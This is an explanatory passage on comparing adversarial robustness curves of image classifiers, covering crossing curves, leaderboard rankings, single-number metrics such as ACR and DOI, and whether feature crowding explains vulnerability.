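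Larger models have more dimensions, but they aren't necessarily less crowded. Stevinson and colleagues point out that larger models need larger autoencoders, which suggests that the number of features grows with the number of dimensions. They add that larger language models are only slightly more robust to attacks unless developers train them to resist. We'd expect this if crowding caused the vulnerability and stayed about the same as models grew, but many other explanations would fit equally well. Stevinson and colleagues conjecture that their mechanism extends to the largest models.

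## How should the curves of two models be compared?

If one model's robustness curve is above another's at every perturbation size ε, the first model is more robust under the norm used to measure ε. But the curves of trained networks often cross, and then which model is more robust depends on ε.

### Crossing curves

Risse and colleagues compared five CIFAR-10 networks that share one small design and differ in training. Two had ordinary training and adversarial training. A third method, KW, minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, which it gets from a convex approximation of what the network can output. MMR + AT combines adversarial training with a penalty for small margins, and MMR-UNIV uses a margin penalty meant to help under every norm. Here are their L∞ results, converted from error rates to robust accuracy:

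| ε | Ordinary | Adversarial training | KW | MMR + AT | MMR-UNIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 40% | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 1% | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

At 1/255, adversarial training has the lowest error of the five, 0.38. At 4/255 and 8/255, KW has the lowest, 0.57 and 0.73. Between the smallest and largest of these sizes, the adversarially trained network loses 54 points and the KW network only 30. All three sizes are within the usual range for CIFAR-10, so a paper could report any one of them without raising eyebrows. (The one-point gap between adversarial training and MMR-UNIV at 8/255 is too small to take seriously after rounding.)

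Risse and colleagues also prove that comparing two classifiers at a finite list of perturbation sizes cannot, in general, determine which is more robust. For any two finite sets of sizes that don't overlap, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers for which one classifier is more robust at every size in the first set and the other is more robust at every size in the second.

The proof needs only a number line. Classifier A answers "1" for any number above −10, and classifier B answers "1" for any number above 10. Four inputs with the label 0 lie 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5 below −10. Three inputs with the label 1 lie 0.5, 2.5 and 2.5 above 10. Both classifiers get all seven right. Only the 0s are close to A's boundary and only the 1s are close to B's, so we can shape each curve separately.

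| ε | Still correct under A | Still correct under B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 2 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 3 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 4 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

The curves cross three times, and more inputs would allow more crossings. But this dataset was built only to make the curves cross, so how often they cross on real data has to be measured.

### Rankings of 30 defences

The best evidence that rankings depend on perturbation size comes from Scionis and colleagues, who in 2026 used AutoAttack to rank 30 robust networks at ten perturbation sizes (ε). Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places as ε varied. Under L∞, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places.

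Ranks can exaggerate small differences, though. At 8/255, two of the CIFAR-10 networks tie at 67.8%, and different results on a few images could put them one or more places apart. Many curves bunch together near ε = 0 and where accuracy approaches zero, so trivial differences can change their ranks there.

Pairs of networks with a wide gap in accuracy are more convincing evidence that rankings can change with perturbation size. On CIFAR-10 under L2, one network leads another by 70.3% to 58.9% at ε = 0.5, the standard size, but falls behind at larger sizes. On ImageNet under L∞, a network that leads by almost nine points at 4/255 also falls behind at larger sizes. Both gaps are too wide to be explained by sampling error on 1,000 images.

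Changing the norm reorders the CIFAR-10 networks even more. The leader under L∞, measured over the whole curve, is 13th of 20 under L0, 14th under L1 and 16th under L2. A network trained against L1 attacks ranks first under L1 and third under L0 and L2, but 16th under L∞. Training against several norms at once doesn't guarantee a good result under each of them. The network trained against L1, L2 and L∞ together ranks 15th under L∞. The ImageNet rankings are steadier, with the same three networks in the top four under every norm. This may be because all ten ImageNet networks were trained against L∞ attacks.

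Dong and colleagues had concluded more hopefully in 2019 that adversarial training against L∞ also gives good robustness under L2. Both findings can be true, because they compared eight networks per dataset, and several were weak defences that other researchers had already broken. An L∞-trained network can seem robust under L2 compared with those defences and still be less robust than networks trained specifically for L2.

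Changing the norm can change how two classifiers rank, even when both are linear, because it stretches each one's curve by a different factor. Two curves that don't cross under L∞ can therefore cross under L2, as in an example from Risse and colleagues.

### Reducing a curve to one number

Someone who has to choose one model will want a single score. Most scores based on height are a weighted average of the curve,

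∫ ρ(ε) w(ε) dε,

where the weight w(ε) reflects how much each size matters. A leaderboard at 8/255 puts all the weight on that size. The area under the curve weights every size equally. Neither avoids a judgement about which perturbations matter.

Another summary is the median distance to error, the ε at which robust accuracy falls to 50%. It is zero for any classifier that misclassifies more than half of its unperturbed inputs, and it doesn't show how the curve falls before or after the 50% point. Convex and RSE, two CIFAR-10 networks in Dong and colleagues' benchmark, illustrate the problem. Convex uses the same kind of provable training as KW, while RSE adds random noise and averages the predictions. The results are for an L∞ attack very similar to PGD.

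| Network | Clean accuracy | Median distance | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | 66.3% | 0.016 | 34.3% |
| RSE | 86.1% | 0.018 | 23.5% |

RSE has the higher clean accuracy and the larger median distance, but Convex is 11 points more accurate at 8/255 (0.031). Their curves must cross between 0.018 and 0.031.

The area under the curve uses every distance, because it equals their mean. But a mean lets a few very robust inputs make up for many fragile ones. For certified curves, researchers call the same quantity the average certified radius (ACR):

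ACR = (1/N) × the sum of r(x) over the correctly classified inputs,

where N counts all the inputs, so a misclassified one contributes zero. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) treats this as a strength, since the score then reflects both accuracy and robustness. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues the opposite, with results like these for classifiers smoothed with noise of σ = 0.25:

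| Training | ACR | Accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.486 | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 32.4% |
| Modified | 0.554 | 75.0% | 67.1% | 58.1% | 48.1% |

The modified training raises the score by 14% but lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs by 6.3 points. With two classes, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(pA), where pA is the share of noisy copies classified correctly, so the radius grows steeply as pA approaches 1. At σ = 0.25, raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.19 to the radius. For an input on the brink of error, the same gain requires raising pA from 0.5 to about 0.78. A training method can therefore increase the average radius by raising pA on easy inputs, even if it misclassifies more of the hard ones.

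### Two attempts at a better area

A plain area has another odd property. A classifier that answers "cat" for every CIFAR-10 image scores 10% at every ε, because no perturbation can change its answer. Its area grows without limit as the range of ε widens. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, count only the area above that baseline. If N is now the accuracy of such a naive classifier, their Accuracy-Robustness Area is

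ARA = ∫ (ρ(ε) − N) dε,

taken over the sizes where ρ(ε) is above N. They divide each perturbation's L2 length by √d, where d is the number of pixel values, so that images of different sizes share a scale on which 1 is the change from all black to all white. If the curve falls in a straight line from clean accuracy A to the baseline at size S, the area is a triangle, ½S(A − N).

They compare their own CIFAR-10 network with an adversarially trained one from another group:

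| | Clean accuracy | Size at which accuracy reaches 10% | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 90.9% | about 0.03 | 0.0124 |
| Network by Woods and colleagues | 68.4% | about 0.07 | 0.0197 |

By this score, the network with 68.4% clean accuracy is far better. But it is less accurate than the other network until ε reaches about 0.013, which is an ordinary L2 length of 0.72, so the other network would be more accurate at the standard L2 size of 0.5. Woods and colleagues could reply that people generally can't see a change of 0.013 either, so there's no reason to stop at 0.5. Both positions are reasonable, but a reader who sees only the ARA can't tell that the ranking depends on the perturbation size.

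Scionis and colleagues built the Defense Optimality Index (DOI) to rank defences without choosing an ε. For each image, they take the largest distance to error that any network in their pool achieves. These distances define an imaginary best defence, whose curve they call the defence frontier. The index is

DOI = area under the network's curve / area under the frontier.

Suppose network A's distances on three images are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and network B's are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The frontier's are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.4. A's mean is 0.3, so its DOI is 75%. B's mean is 0.27, so its DOI is 67%. A scores higher because it is very robust on one image, but B is more accurate at smaller perturbations. At ε = 0.15, B gets all three images right and A gets only two, and B is still ahead at 0.25.

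If someone adds a network with distances of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the frontier's mean rises to 0.53, and the scores of A and B drop to 56% and 50% although neither has changed. Their ranking stays the same, because every network's area is divided by the same number. Ranking by DOI is therefore the same as ranking by mean distance. The DOI has the same weakness as any area measure, and its scores are comparable only within a fixed pool. Scionis and colleagues release their pool for this reason, and they also advise users to consider which part of the curve matters to them.

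In their results, the CIFAR-10 network with the highest L∞ index (87.7%) scores 66.7% at 8/255, while the network with the second-highest index (83.8%) scores 67.9%. The first network's curve must be higher at other perturbation sizes, but we can't tell which from the index.

None of these numbers measures steepness. In the comparison by Woods and colleagues, the adversarially trained network loses about 27 points per 0.01 of ε on average, and their own network loses about eight. We can't recover either figure from the ARA. To compare steepness, we could report the perturbation sizes at which a model has lost a quarter and three quarters of its originally correct answers. The gap between these sizes shows how abrupt the fall is, and their values show how early it comes.

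### A fair comparison

We should evaluate both models on the same test images under the same norm, with ε measured on the same scale. The scale is easy to get wrong because many networks first rescale pixel values. If a network divides them by 0.25, a change of 0.03 in the image becomes 0.12 inside the network. We should measure ε on the original image, before rescaling. If the networks take images of different sizes, we should also divide L2 lengths by √d, as Dong and colleagues do for ImageNet.

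Equal attack effort is harder to arrange. Dong and colleagues used the same attack settings for every network, which is a sensible start, but an attack can work better on one network than on another. When they attacked RSE and Convex with DeepFool, which searches for the nearest decision boundary, RSE had the higher accuracy at 8/255 (35.9% to 32.9%), and their curves no longer crossed. DeepFool was the stronger attack on Convex but the weaker one on RSE. A fair curve for each network uses the smallest distance at which any attack succeeds on each image.

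Some defences need to be tested with an attack designed for them. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a method called MeanSparse that adds an operation to a trained network to suppress small variations in its features. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71% for the original network and 75.28% with MeanSparse. An attack adapted to get useful gradients through the new operation lowered the second figure to 73.10%. With a different network on CIFAR-100, an adapted attack turned an apparent gain of about two points into a loss of 0.4 points. Using the same attack settings for both models favoured the new defence in both cases. A fair comparison requires trying as hard to break the new model as others have tried to break the old one.

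Using the same images for both models also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that at some ε, only model A classifies 50 of 1,000 images correctly, and only model B classifies another 20 correctly. A leads by (50 − 20)/1,000 = 3 points. The standard error is about √(50 + 20)/1,000, or 0.8 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 1.4 to 4.6 points. If A scored 60% and B scored 57% on separate samples of 1,000 images, the interval would run from about −1.3 to 7.3 points, and we couldn't say which was better.

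To compare whole curves, we can draw 1,000 images at random with replacement, keeping each image's distances for the two models together, and recompute the difference between the curves. Repeating this many times gives a band around the difference. We should claim that the curves cross only if the band is clearly above zero at one perturbation size and clearly below it at another. The band accounts for the choice of images but not the randomness of training, so a claim that one training method beats another needs several networks trained by each method.

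Clean accuracy should have its own column. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100, the first-place network has 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% clean accuracy, while the third-place network has 41.80% and 83.08%. Many users would give up 0.9 points of robust accuracy for eight points of clean accuracy, but a ranking by robust accuracy alone puts the network with lower clean accuracy first. It also helps to plot ρ(ε)/ρ(0), the share of originally correct answers that remain correct, because a model with higher clean accuracy can lose more points.

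The range of ε over which two curves are compared should depend on the data. For CIFAR-10 under L∞, the classes are too close together for any classifier to be perfectly robust beyond ε = 0.135. Dong and colleagues found that TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy, was more accurate than standard adversarial training at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. The reversal is real but should count for little, because no classifier can be right about every image at 0.15.

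People may become unsure of the right label well before that limit. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) ran a small test of people on attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best network at 8/255. They estimated from it that human accuracy would level off near 90%, because some of the attacked images no longer match their original labels. A comparison that runs far past 8/255 may therefore count a model as correct for keeping a label that no longer fits the image.

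### Rejecting a model cheaply

We can reject a new model using a weaker attack than we used on the established one, but we can't approve it on that basis. Suppose we attacked the established model with 12,000 queries per image and the new one with only 4,000. If the new model's curve is already lower at every ε, we can stop, because more queries can't raise it. If it is higher at any ε, we have to continue, because the remaining 8,000 queries might lower it.

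Scionis and colleagues demonstrate this with the L∞ leader as the established model and a network trained against three norms as the candidate. After 4,000 queries, the candidate's curve was below the leader's everywhere. At 8/255, the candidate was at 36.0% and the leader at 66.7%. The candidate is rejected only for L∞. Under L1, it has more than twice the leader's DOI.

The rule also relies on the established model's curve, which is only an upper bound. A new attack could lower that curve enough to make the candidate look better. We could rule this out only if the candidate's measured accuracy were below the established model's certified accuracy, but few large networks have useful certificates.

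### The case for a fixed size

RobustBench ranks networks by robust accuracy at one perturbation size per norm, such as 8/255 for L∞ on CIFAR-10. One good reason to use a single size is that it takes less computation. AutoAttack stops on an image as soon as one of its attacks succeeds, so under L∞ it used between 192 and 6,691 queries per image on the 13 held-out networks. The 12,000-query combination uses more but returns a whole curve, whereas tracing a curve with AutoAttack requires running it again at every size.

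Comparability is a stronger reason for fixing the size. The *RobustBench* paper already drew on more than 120 evaluations, all with the same attack at the same sizes. If every team could choose its own ε, each could pick one that favoured its method, and the crossing theorem shows that such a choice can exist. A fixed size prevents this, though it also lets designers tune their training to that size. The maintainers apply similar reasoning to the attack. Their FAQ describes attacks tailored to each defence as valuable but very time-consuming and impossible to standardise, so RobustBench restricts which defences can enter and runs one standard test on all of them.

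A fixed perturbation size also defines the threat a model must withstand. An engineer deciding whether a system withstands changes of up to 8/255 needs the height of the curve at 8/255, and a better score at 16/255 doesn't help. This argument holds only if 8/255 is a realistic limit on what an attacker can do. For CIFAR-10, 8/255 is mostly a convention, and Risse and colleagues say they know of no stated reasons for the usual sizes.

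Since its early days, the RobustBench leaderboard has added a column for the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has achieved, and MeanSparse lost first place on CIFAR-10 as a result. In early April 2026, the leader for L∞ on CIFAR-10 was the network by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71%, up from 65.87% for the leader in an early version from about 2020. The CIFAR-100 leader dated from 2023, and that board had no entry newer than 2024. Progress at the standard perturbation size may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting. The leaderboard is still useful for checking whether a new defence is competitive, but we need both models' curves to show that one loses accuracy sooner or more steeply than the other.

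## Can the shape of a curve reveal how crowded a model's features are?

Two networks can have exactly the same robustness curve even though only one of them crowds its features. In the network with four features evenly spaced in the plane, an active feature of strength a is 0.5a from an error. If a is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the distances are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, and

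ρ(ε) = 1 − 2ε.

If each of the four features has its own dimension instead, the distance to error is 0.707a. But suppose this network's inputs are weaker, with strengths spread evenly from 0 to 0.707. The largest distance is then 0.707 × 0.707 = 0.5, and the curve is again 1 − 2ε. (This example is a calculation from the earlier formulas, not a published result.)

For any amount of crowding, an uncrowded network with weaker signals can produce the same curve. With 12 features in the plane, the distance is 0.106a, and an uncrowded network whose strengths run from 0 to 0.15 has the same curve. The curve depends on the signal strength multiplied by a geometric factor, so we can't use it to separate the two.

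Plotting the curve under several norms helps a little in telling crowded networks from uncrowded ones. In the four-feature example, the L2 curves match, but the L∞ curve reaches zero at 0.25 for the crowded network and 0.35 for the uncrowded one. However, an uncrowded network can also match the crowded one's L∞ curve if it has two inputs for each feature and adds each pair together. An attacker can then use four inputs to make one feature overtake another, as in the crowded network. The distances in both networks are a/4 under L∞, a/2 under L2 and a under L1, so all three curves are the same if the strengths are the same.

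An important difference between these two networks is that only the crowded one changes its answer before another feature has become the strongest. But the curve also counts the uncrowded network's changes as errors, and we can't recompute the right answer for a perturbed photograph the way we can in a toy task.

### Other causes of an early or steep fall

Besides crowding, weak signals could explain a curve's shape. So could a large number of weak input features, as in the averaging classifier, or a difference in the scale used for ε.

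More classes can also make accuracy fall sooner. Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, tested this while keeping the final task the same. They picked one CIFAR-10 class, such as dogs, and adversarially trained nine networks. The first learned only "dog" and "other". Each later network separated one more class from "other", until the last used all ten labels. An attack counted only if it moved a dog out of the dog class or another image into it, so mistaking a cat for a truck didn't count.

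On average over 20 random class orders, robust accuracy fell as the number of labels rose. Going from ten labels to six made little difference, but networks with four or two labels were significantly more robust. With ordinary training, extra labels slightly improved accuracy on unperturbed images.

The last layer of these ResNet-18 networks had plenty of room even for ten classes, but the extra labels may have led the networks to learn more features in earlier layers. Crowding there could then be part of the explanation, though Qian and colleagues didn't measure it.

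In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) found the same trend on MNIST as they increased the number of digits from two to ten. They kept the training set at 10,000 images and aimed for similar clean accuracy. But they started with 0 and 1, which look very different, so adding digits probably also reduced the distance between the closest classes. In another test, they trained the same network design on three datasets with 11 classes each, and robustness was higher where the classes were further apart relative to the spread within each class. The data can therefore change the curve even when the design and the number of classes stay the same.

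*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) also reports that vulnerability rises with the number of classes, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of photographed house numbers. A theorem in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) gives a reason to expect this. It sets a minimum for the share of inputs that lie close to an error, and for five or more equally likely classes, that minimum rises with the number of classes. The theorem applies to any classifier, whatever features it uses, as long as the data meet its assumptions.

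### Low-rank and badly conditioned weights

A weight matrix stretches some directions more than others. Its condition number is the largest stretch divided by the smallest, and *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) explains that limiting this number limits how strongly a layer can respond to a perturbation. If the condition number is 4, the matrix can stretch a perturbation up to four times as much as it stretches the signal.

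This matters for crowding because engineers often compress networks by lowering the rank of their weight matrices (the number of independent directions a matrix can pass on). Lower rank leaves fewer dimensions for the features, so if the compressed network is easier to attack, crowding is a plausible cause, but not a certain one.

Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023), in *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, blame the condition number instead. They found that it grew rapidly when they trained low-rank networks in the usual ways, so they developed a method that keeps it small. Here are some of their L∞ results for VGG16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10:

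| Network | ε = 0 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 90.9% | 75.2% | 58.5% | 46.4% |
| Low-rank, half the weights | 90.0% | 68.0% | 49.2% | 38.6% |
| Low-rank, half the weights, condition numbers limited to 1.1 | 91.2% | 75.4% | 62.0% | 52.1% |

The two compressed networks have about the same number of dimensions, but their accuracies differ by almost 14 points at ε = 0.006. The one with limited condition numbers does better than the full network. So the early fall of the other compressed network can't be due to its lower rank alone.

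Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025), in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar effect on aerial photographs. They removed 95% of VGG16's weights with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Under perturbations of L2 size 0.05, the compressed network scored 88.0% and the full one 86.7%. At 0.3, the compressed network scored only 43.4%, compared with 55.0% for the full one, so its curve fell more steeply. In one layer they examined, the compressed network's condition number was 3.38, compared with 1.97 in the full network. A training penalty on poor conditioning raised the compressed network's accuracy at 0.3 to 53.3%.

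Both papers rely mainly on attacks that take a single gradient step, so some of the improvement might disappear under a stronger attack. Good conditioning also isn't enough for robustness. When Savostianova and colleagues trained uncompressed MNIST networks with every condition number fixed at 1, one scored only 62.6% at ε = 0.06, compared with 93.3% for an ordinary network.

Conditioning and crowding are different properties. The network with 12 evenly spaced features in the plane has a condition number of 1, the best possible, even though it has six features per dimension. A network with two features in two dimensions isn't crowded, but if it reads the second feature at a quarter of its true strength, its condition number is 4. An input with only that feature active is then 0.24a from an error instead of 0.707a.

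### Weak attacks can make a curve look too flat

A weak attack can make one network's curve look flatter than another's when it isn't. Qian and colleagues built a ten-class classifier out of ten binary networks and compared it with a single ten-class network. These are their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under L∞:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | 8/255, C&W attack | 8/255, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
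| Single network | 76.6% | 51.1% | 43.2% |
| Ten binary networks | 80.5% | 63.8% | 44.4% |

Under C&W, the single network loses 26 points and the combined classifier loses 17. Under PGD, which is the stronger attack on both, the single network loses 33 and the combined classifier loses 36. Someone who used only C&W would conclude that the combined classifier's curve is flatter, but under PGD it is slightly steeper.

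Changing a network's loss function can cause a similar problem. Li and colleagues compared networks with two kinds of output layer, each with a matching loss. One kind lost accuracy faster up to about ε = 0.1, and the other's accuracy fell further after that. The difference could come from the networks or from the single-step attack, which used a different loss on each.

### Equal crowding can give different curves

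The inference fails in the other direction too, because the arrangement of the features also matters. One of the uneven arrangements that Stevinson and colleagues describe has three features at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. If strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1, its slope compares with those of evenly spaced features as follows:

| Features in the plane | Features per dimension | Accuracy lost per unit of ε |
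|---|---|---|
| Three, evenly spaced | 1.5 | 1.41 |
| Four, evenly spaced | 2 | 2.00 |
| Three, at 0, 45 and 90 degrees | 1.5 | 2.80 |

The most crowded network doesn't have the steepest curve. The two networks with three features are equally crowded, but one has a curve twice as steep as the other's.

Some changes in how features are arranged don't affect the curve. For example, if four features form two opposite pairs, the pairs can cross at any angle without changing it. Tilting one pair creates interference between features that didn't interfere before, but each input still gives its strongest reading on the same feature as before.

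Trained networks show the same mismatch. Gorton and Lewis found a dip at opposite pairs, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports that adversarial training sometimes increased the number of effective features. A flatter curve therefore doesn't prove that a model's features are less crowded.

### An experiment that would isolate crowding

To find out what crowding does to the curve, we would have to change it while keeping the other causes fixed:

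1. Choose one dataset and keep its images and classes the same throughout.
2. Train networks that differ only in the width of one narrow layer, with several networks for each width.
3. Match their clean accuracy, and use a penalty like the one by Schotthöfer and colleagues to keep the condition numbers similar.
4. Measure the overlaps between features in the narrow layer.
5. Run several strong attacks on every image, keep the smallest distance that any of them finds, and plot the whole curve.
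6. Plot the curves again, dividing each network's ε by the size at which it has lost half of its originally correct answers.

Step 4 is necessary because a wider layer may learn more features, leaving the crowding unchanged. This could explain why Fawzi and colleagues found in 2015 that widening a one-layer convolutional network barely affected its robustness. It's also possible that crowding didn't matter in that network. They didn't measure its features, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

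The two plots separate how early accuracy falls from the shape of the fall. In the simple derivation, crowding squeezes the curve towards zero without changing its shape. If that holds for trained networks, accuracy should fall sooner for narrower networks in the first plot, and all the curves should coincide in the second, rescaled plot. If the curves still differ after rescaling, crowding must also change how the distances are spread, perhaps by bringing some classes closer together than others.

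Existing studies have done parts of this:

| Study | What varied | Same data and classes? | Similar clean accuracy? | Perturbation sizes above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevinson and colleagues, toy classifiers | Classes and width | No | Yes | One |
| Stevinson and colleagues, transformers on CIFAR-10 | Width | Yes | No | One |
| Stevinson and colleagues, ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 | Width | Yes | Yes | None |
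| Savostianova and colleagues | Rank and conditioning | Yes | Mostly | Six |
| Qian and colleagues | Number of labels | Same images, different labels | Nearly | Several |

The ResNet-50 experiment comes closest to testing this, but its results cover only the structure of the attacks. A good first test would be to attack its 20 networks, five at each of four widths, at a range of perturbation sizes, though this would only test crowding among the classes, not among the features in earlier layers.

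### What a curve can suggest

In a simple network, a curve that stays high gives more information about crowding than one that falls early. Suppose n features are evenly spread over m dimensions. If n is greater than m + 1, at least two features must have an overlap of zero or more, so some input of strength a is at most a√(m/2n) from an error. If every input has strength 1 and accuracy stays at 100% until ε = 0.5, the network can't have more than two features per dimension. An early fall doesn't set an upper or lower limit on crowding, because weak signals or bad conditioning can cause it without any crowding.

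In a deep network, a high curve doesn't even limit how crowded the features can be, because earlier layers may shrink a perturbation before it reaches them. An image classifier's curve can therefore only give us a reason to examine the network's features directly. That reason is stronger if the accuracy of another network with the same training data, classes, clean accuracy and conditioning falls later under equally strong attacks.

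Inside the network, we'd need to measure the features' directions and overlaps, how strongly ordinary images activate them, and how far a change in the pixels can move them. Class directions and sparse autoencoders give only partial measurements of these.

We'd also need to test whether the overlaps cause the errors. In the simple networks, we can take a perturbation that only just causes an error and undo its changes to every feature except the two competing for the answer. If crowding allowed a smaller perturbation to cause the error, the original answer should return. If the signal was just weak, the error should remain, because the perturbation worked by changing the two competing features directly.
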